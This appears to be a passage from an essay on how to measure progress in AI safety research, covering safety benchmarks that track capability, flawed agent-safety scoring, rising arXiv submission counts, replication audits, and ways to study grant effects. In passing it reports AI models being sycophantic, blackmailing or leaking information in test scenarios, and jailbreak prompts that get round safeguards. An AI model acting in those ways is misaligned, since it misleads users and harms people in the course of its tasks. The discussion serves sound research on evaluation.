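| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on scalable oversight | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
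| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Resisting the urge to repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

If the capability score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical ability test has a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with it. The top five "safety" benchmarks are therefore about as strongly correlated with it as the ability tests are. A company could train a larger model, do no safety research, and still report progress on all five, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

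A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the reason, but its score doesn't show how much safety researchers contributed. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mean that the more capable models of the time were more sycophantic.

The models in that study were from 2024 or earlier. Later work has found that benchmarks that don't follow capability often don't agree with each other either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to compare the benchmarks that were largely independent of capability, and many of the correlations between them were very low. The exception was three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

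Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, for example, is supposed to measure bias, but its results matched those of reasoning tests better than those of other bias tests. It is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a company could report less bias when its model had only become better at reasoning. Desai and colleagues point out that two tests can disagree because a concept such as bias has several sides. Even then, no single score can measure progress on the whole concept.

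Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour on R-Judge. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent.

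R-Judge has a fault of its own. Its main score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of its examples are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, and scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower.

We still don't know whether more capable models behave better or worse. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship, with a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios with incentives to blackmail people or leak information, and found a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and noted that the creators of several reported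 more misbehaviour in more capable models. It also found that 34 of the 40 run in a sandbox and 28 score agents by fixed rules. It predicts contradictory conclusions unless researchers deliberately diversify their methods.

### Papers and independent checks

Counting papers avoids the problem of capability, but AI tools have made papers much easier to produce, as submissions to the preprint server arXiv show. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That is annual growth of about 10% over the first eight years and about 40% over the next two. Part of the recent increase comes from authors each submitting more papers, which raises the count without adding anyone to the field.

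On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October. The cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers that month, and they may be too few to change the total much.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of publication depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, when AI now lets people finish real research in days. Many of the extra papers could well be real research done that quickly, but paper counts would still be a poor measure of how many people are at work. The cap also makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones, because they partly reflect the new rule. The problem is probably worst in AI, where submissions to arXiv's main category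 grew more than sixfold in two years.

Peer review doesn't fully prevent AI from inflating counts of conference papers either. The three main machine-learning conferences have kept accepting 20–30% of submissions, so if AI doubles the number of submissions, it roughly doubles the number of accepted papers too. The share of papers about safety, 8.3% in 2026, is a more reliable measure than the number, because AI inflates the counts of safety papers and other papers alike.

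A stricter count would include only results that someone else has confirmed. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a pilot audit from July that looked for five practices in ten alignment papers:

| Practice | Papers out of ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2–40% |
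| Cites independent verification | 0 | 0–28% |
| States remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, but a full study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is under way. Navaie argues that even 28%, the top of the interval, is too low for independent verification to be common.

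The test makes a zero likely, however, because a paper that announces a new result can seldom cite a replication of it. Nobody else has had time to attempt one. To learn how often alignment results hold up, someone would have to search later papers for attempts to repeat them. In Navaie's separate audit of eight influential papers, none earned any credit for full reporting, which includes reporting failures. If researchers leave out what didn't work, a count of their papers will overstate what the field has achieved.

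### Comparing the three measures

Funding changes first, because a grant appears in the records on the day of the award, before anyone has spent it. Headcount rises when organisations hire, and papers usually appear last. Papers are the closest of the three to results, since a paper at least contains a claimed result. Headcount is further away, and funding is the furthest, because a grant shows only that someone had the money to pursue a result.

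| Test | Headcount | Funding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does it move? | Within months of a decision to hire | On the day of an award | Often a year or more after the work begins |
| How directly does it bear on results? | It shows who could produce them | It shows what could pay for them | It shows what researchers say they have found |
| How easily can people inflate it? | Easily, by widening the definition or counting trainees | Easily, by counting the same money twice or multi-year grants in one year | Very easily for papers and many benchmarks, less so for replicated results |
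| Did past changes come before changes in results? | Unknown, because the yearly figures are reconstructions | Unclear, because the largest rise is too recent | Unclear, because papers and capability rose together |

The last row is the most important test and has the least evidence. McAleese's yearly headcounts mostly project each organisation's latest size back to its founding, so they can't show whether hiring came before or after better results.

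The few reliable dates don't suggest that money simply led to papers and then to better models. The number of safety papers at the three conferences more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety more than tripled a year later. Anthropic's audits improved between May and November 2025, too soon for most of that money to have produced anything, and grants don't pay Anthropic's staff. Meanwhile, the expert grades for existential safety stayed very low.

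### More people, more money or better-chosen work

The best argument for more people is that alignment research needs independent checking. Extra funding can help a team run larger experiments, but the team can't independently replicate its own results. If alignment papers rarely get an outside check, the field needs more groups that try to disprove other groups' claims. AI agents may be a poor substitute for these groups. A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models are likely to make the same ones.

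This argument supports recruiting people who will check research, though. A thousand newcomers who each write an unchecked paper would raise the headcount and worsen the shortage of checking. Headcount also leaves out AI tools. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI tools.

When a researcher's AI agents cost more than the researcher, as they may already at OpenAI, spending measures total effort better than headcount does. Money can also pay for independent checks and for the computing that university groups need to study large models. A funder can direct it to a neglected topic within weeks, while training an experienced researcher takes years. But funding records also include money that sits in an account or raises salaries.

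The third view is that the choice of work matters more than the amount. Most of the growth in safety papers comes from outside the safety organisations, so the three-conference study recommends improving the quality, relevance and long-term impact of existing researchers' work instead of only adding papers and researchers.

Anthropic's work in 2025 shows that effort can be a poor measure of progress. To stop its models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, when they act as agents, the company made some new training data and prompts. One researcher, Jon Kutasov, did most of the work, and Leike writes that this kind of misbehaviour has been at essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. The company's scalable-oversight researchers spent a good part of the same year on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

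A low rate in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, and the two problems were not equally hard. The example also depends on hindsight, since nobody could be sure beforehand which project would succeed. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. The three-conference study didn't rate papers by their relevance to existential risk, because language models judge this poorly and even people sometimes contradict each other. If choosing projects well is that difficult, the field may need many people trying different approaches, which again supports a larger headcount.

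### Why the record can't settle it

Since 2022, headcount, funding, paper counts and model capabilities have all risen. Any two series that rise every year have a perfect rank correlation, whether or not one affects the other. Yearly totals from 2022 to 2025 give only four data points and three year-to-year changes.

Wang and colleagues show how misleading such small samples can be. Early results from seven models suggested a trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Four yearly totals for a whole field are even weaker evidence than results from seven models.

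More capable models could also be driving all the trends. They attract donors and researchers, give academics something new to study, and score higher on many safety benchmarks. Headcount and TruthfulQA scores might therefore correlate strongly even if safety researchers had contributed nothing to those scores. Results can also influence funding. If alarming behaviour in a new model leads donors to give more, results will seem to get worse just before funding rises.

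A funder could learn more by following its applicants. Suppose it funds every application that reviewers score at 70 or more out of 100. Applicants who score 69 and 71 are probably much alike, so the grant should explain most of any later difference between them. The funder would follow both groups for three years, including people who left the field. Assessors who didn't know who had won a grant would then judge whether each applicant had produced a result that an independent team could reproduce.

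Some of the rejected applicants would find money elsewhere, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The funder could correct for that:

effect of funding = difference in success rate ÷ difference in share funded

If half of the rejected applicants find other funding, the share funded is 50 percentage points higher among grant winners than among rejected applicants. If 35% of grant winners and 25% of rejected applicants succeed, the effect of funding is 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 20 percentage points. Dividing by 0.50 assumes that money from another source would have helped as much as the grant.

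One round of grants would include too few applicants to reliably detect a modest difference in success rates between funded and unfunded applicants. The UK's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, leaving 41 for comparison. If about 30% of applicants succeeded, groups of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 26 percentage points, but would probably miss a difference of 10 points. Detecting a difference between 25% and 35% would take about 330 applicants in each group, all close to the funding cutoff, so several funders would have to combine many rounds. A lottery among borderline applicants would give stronger evidence, because chance alone would decide who got funded.

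Training programmes could likewise follow the applicants they narrowly reject, to estimate what training adds to a person's later research. But this would miss effects on other people. A new fellow takes up a mentor's time, and a grant may let one group hire a researcher away from another. To include these effects, funders could pair similar research topics, pick one topic from each pair at random for extra money, and compare progress on whole topics several years later. With only a few dozen topics, they could expect to detect only a large effect.
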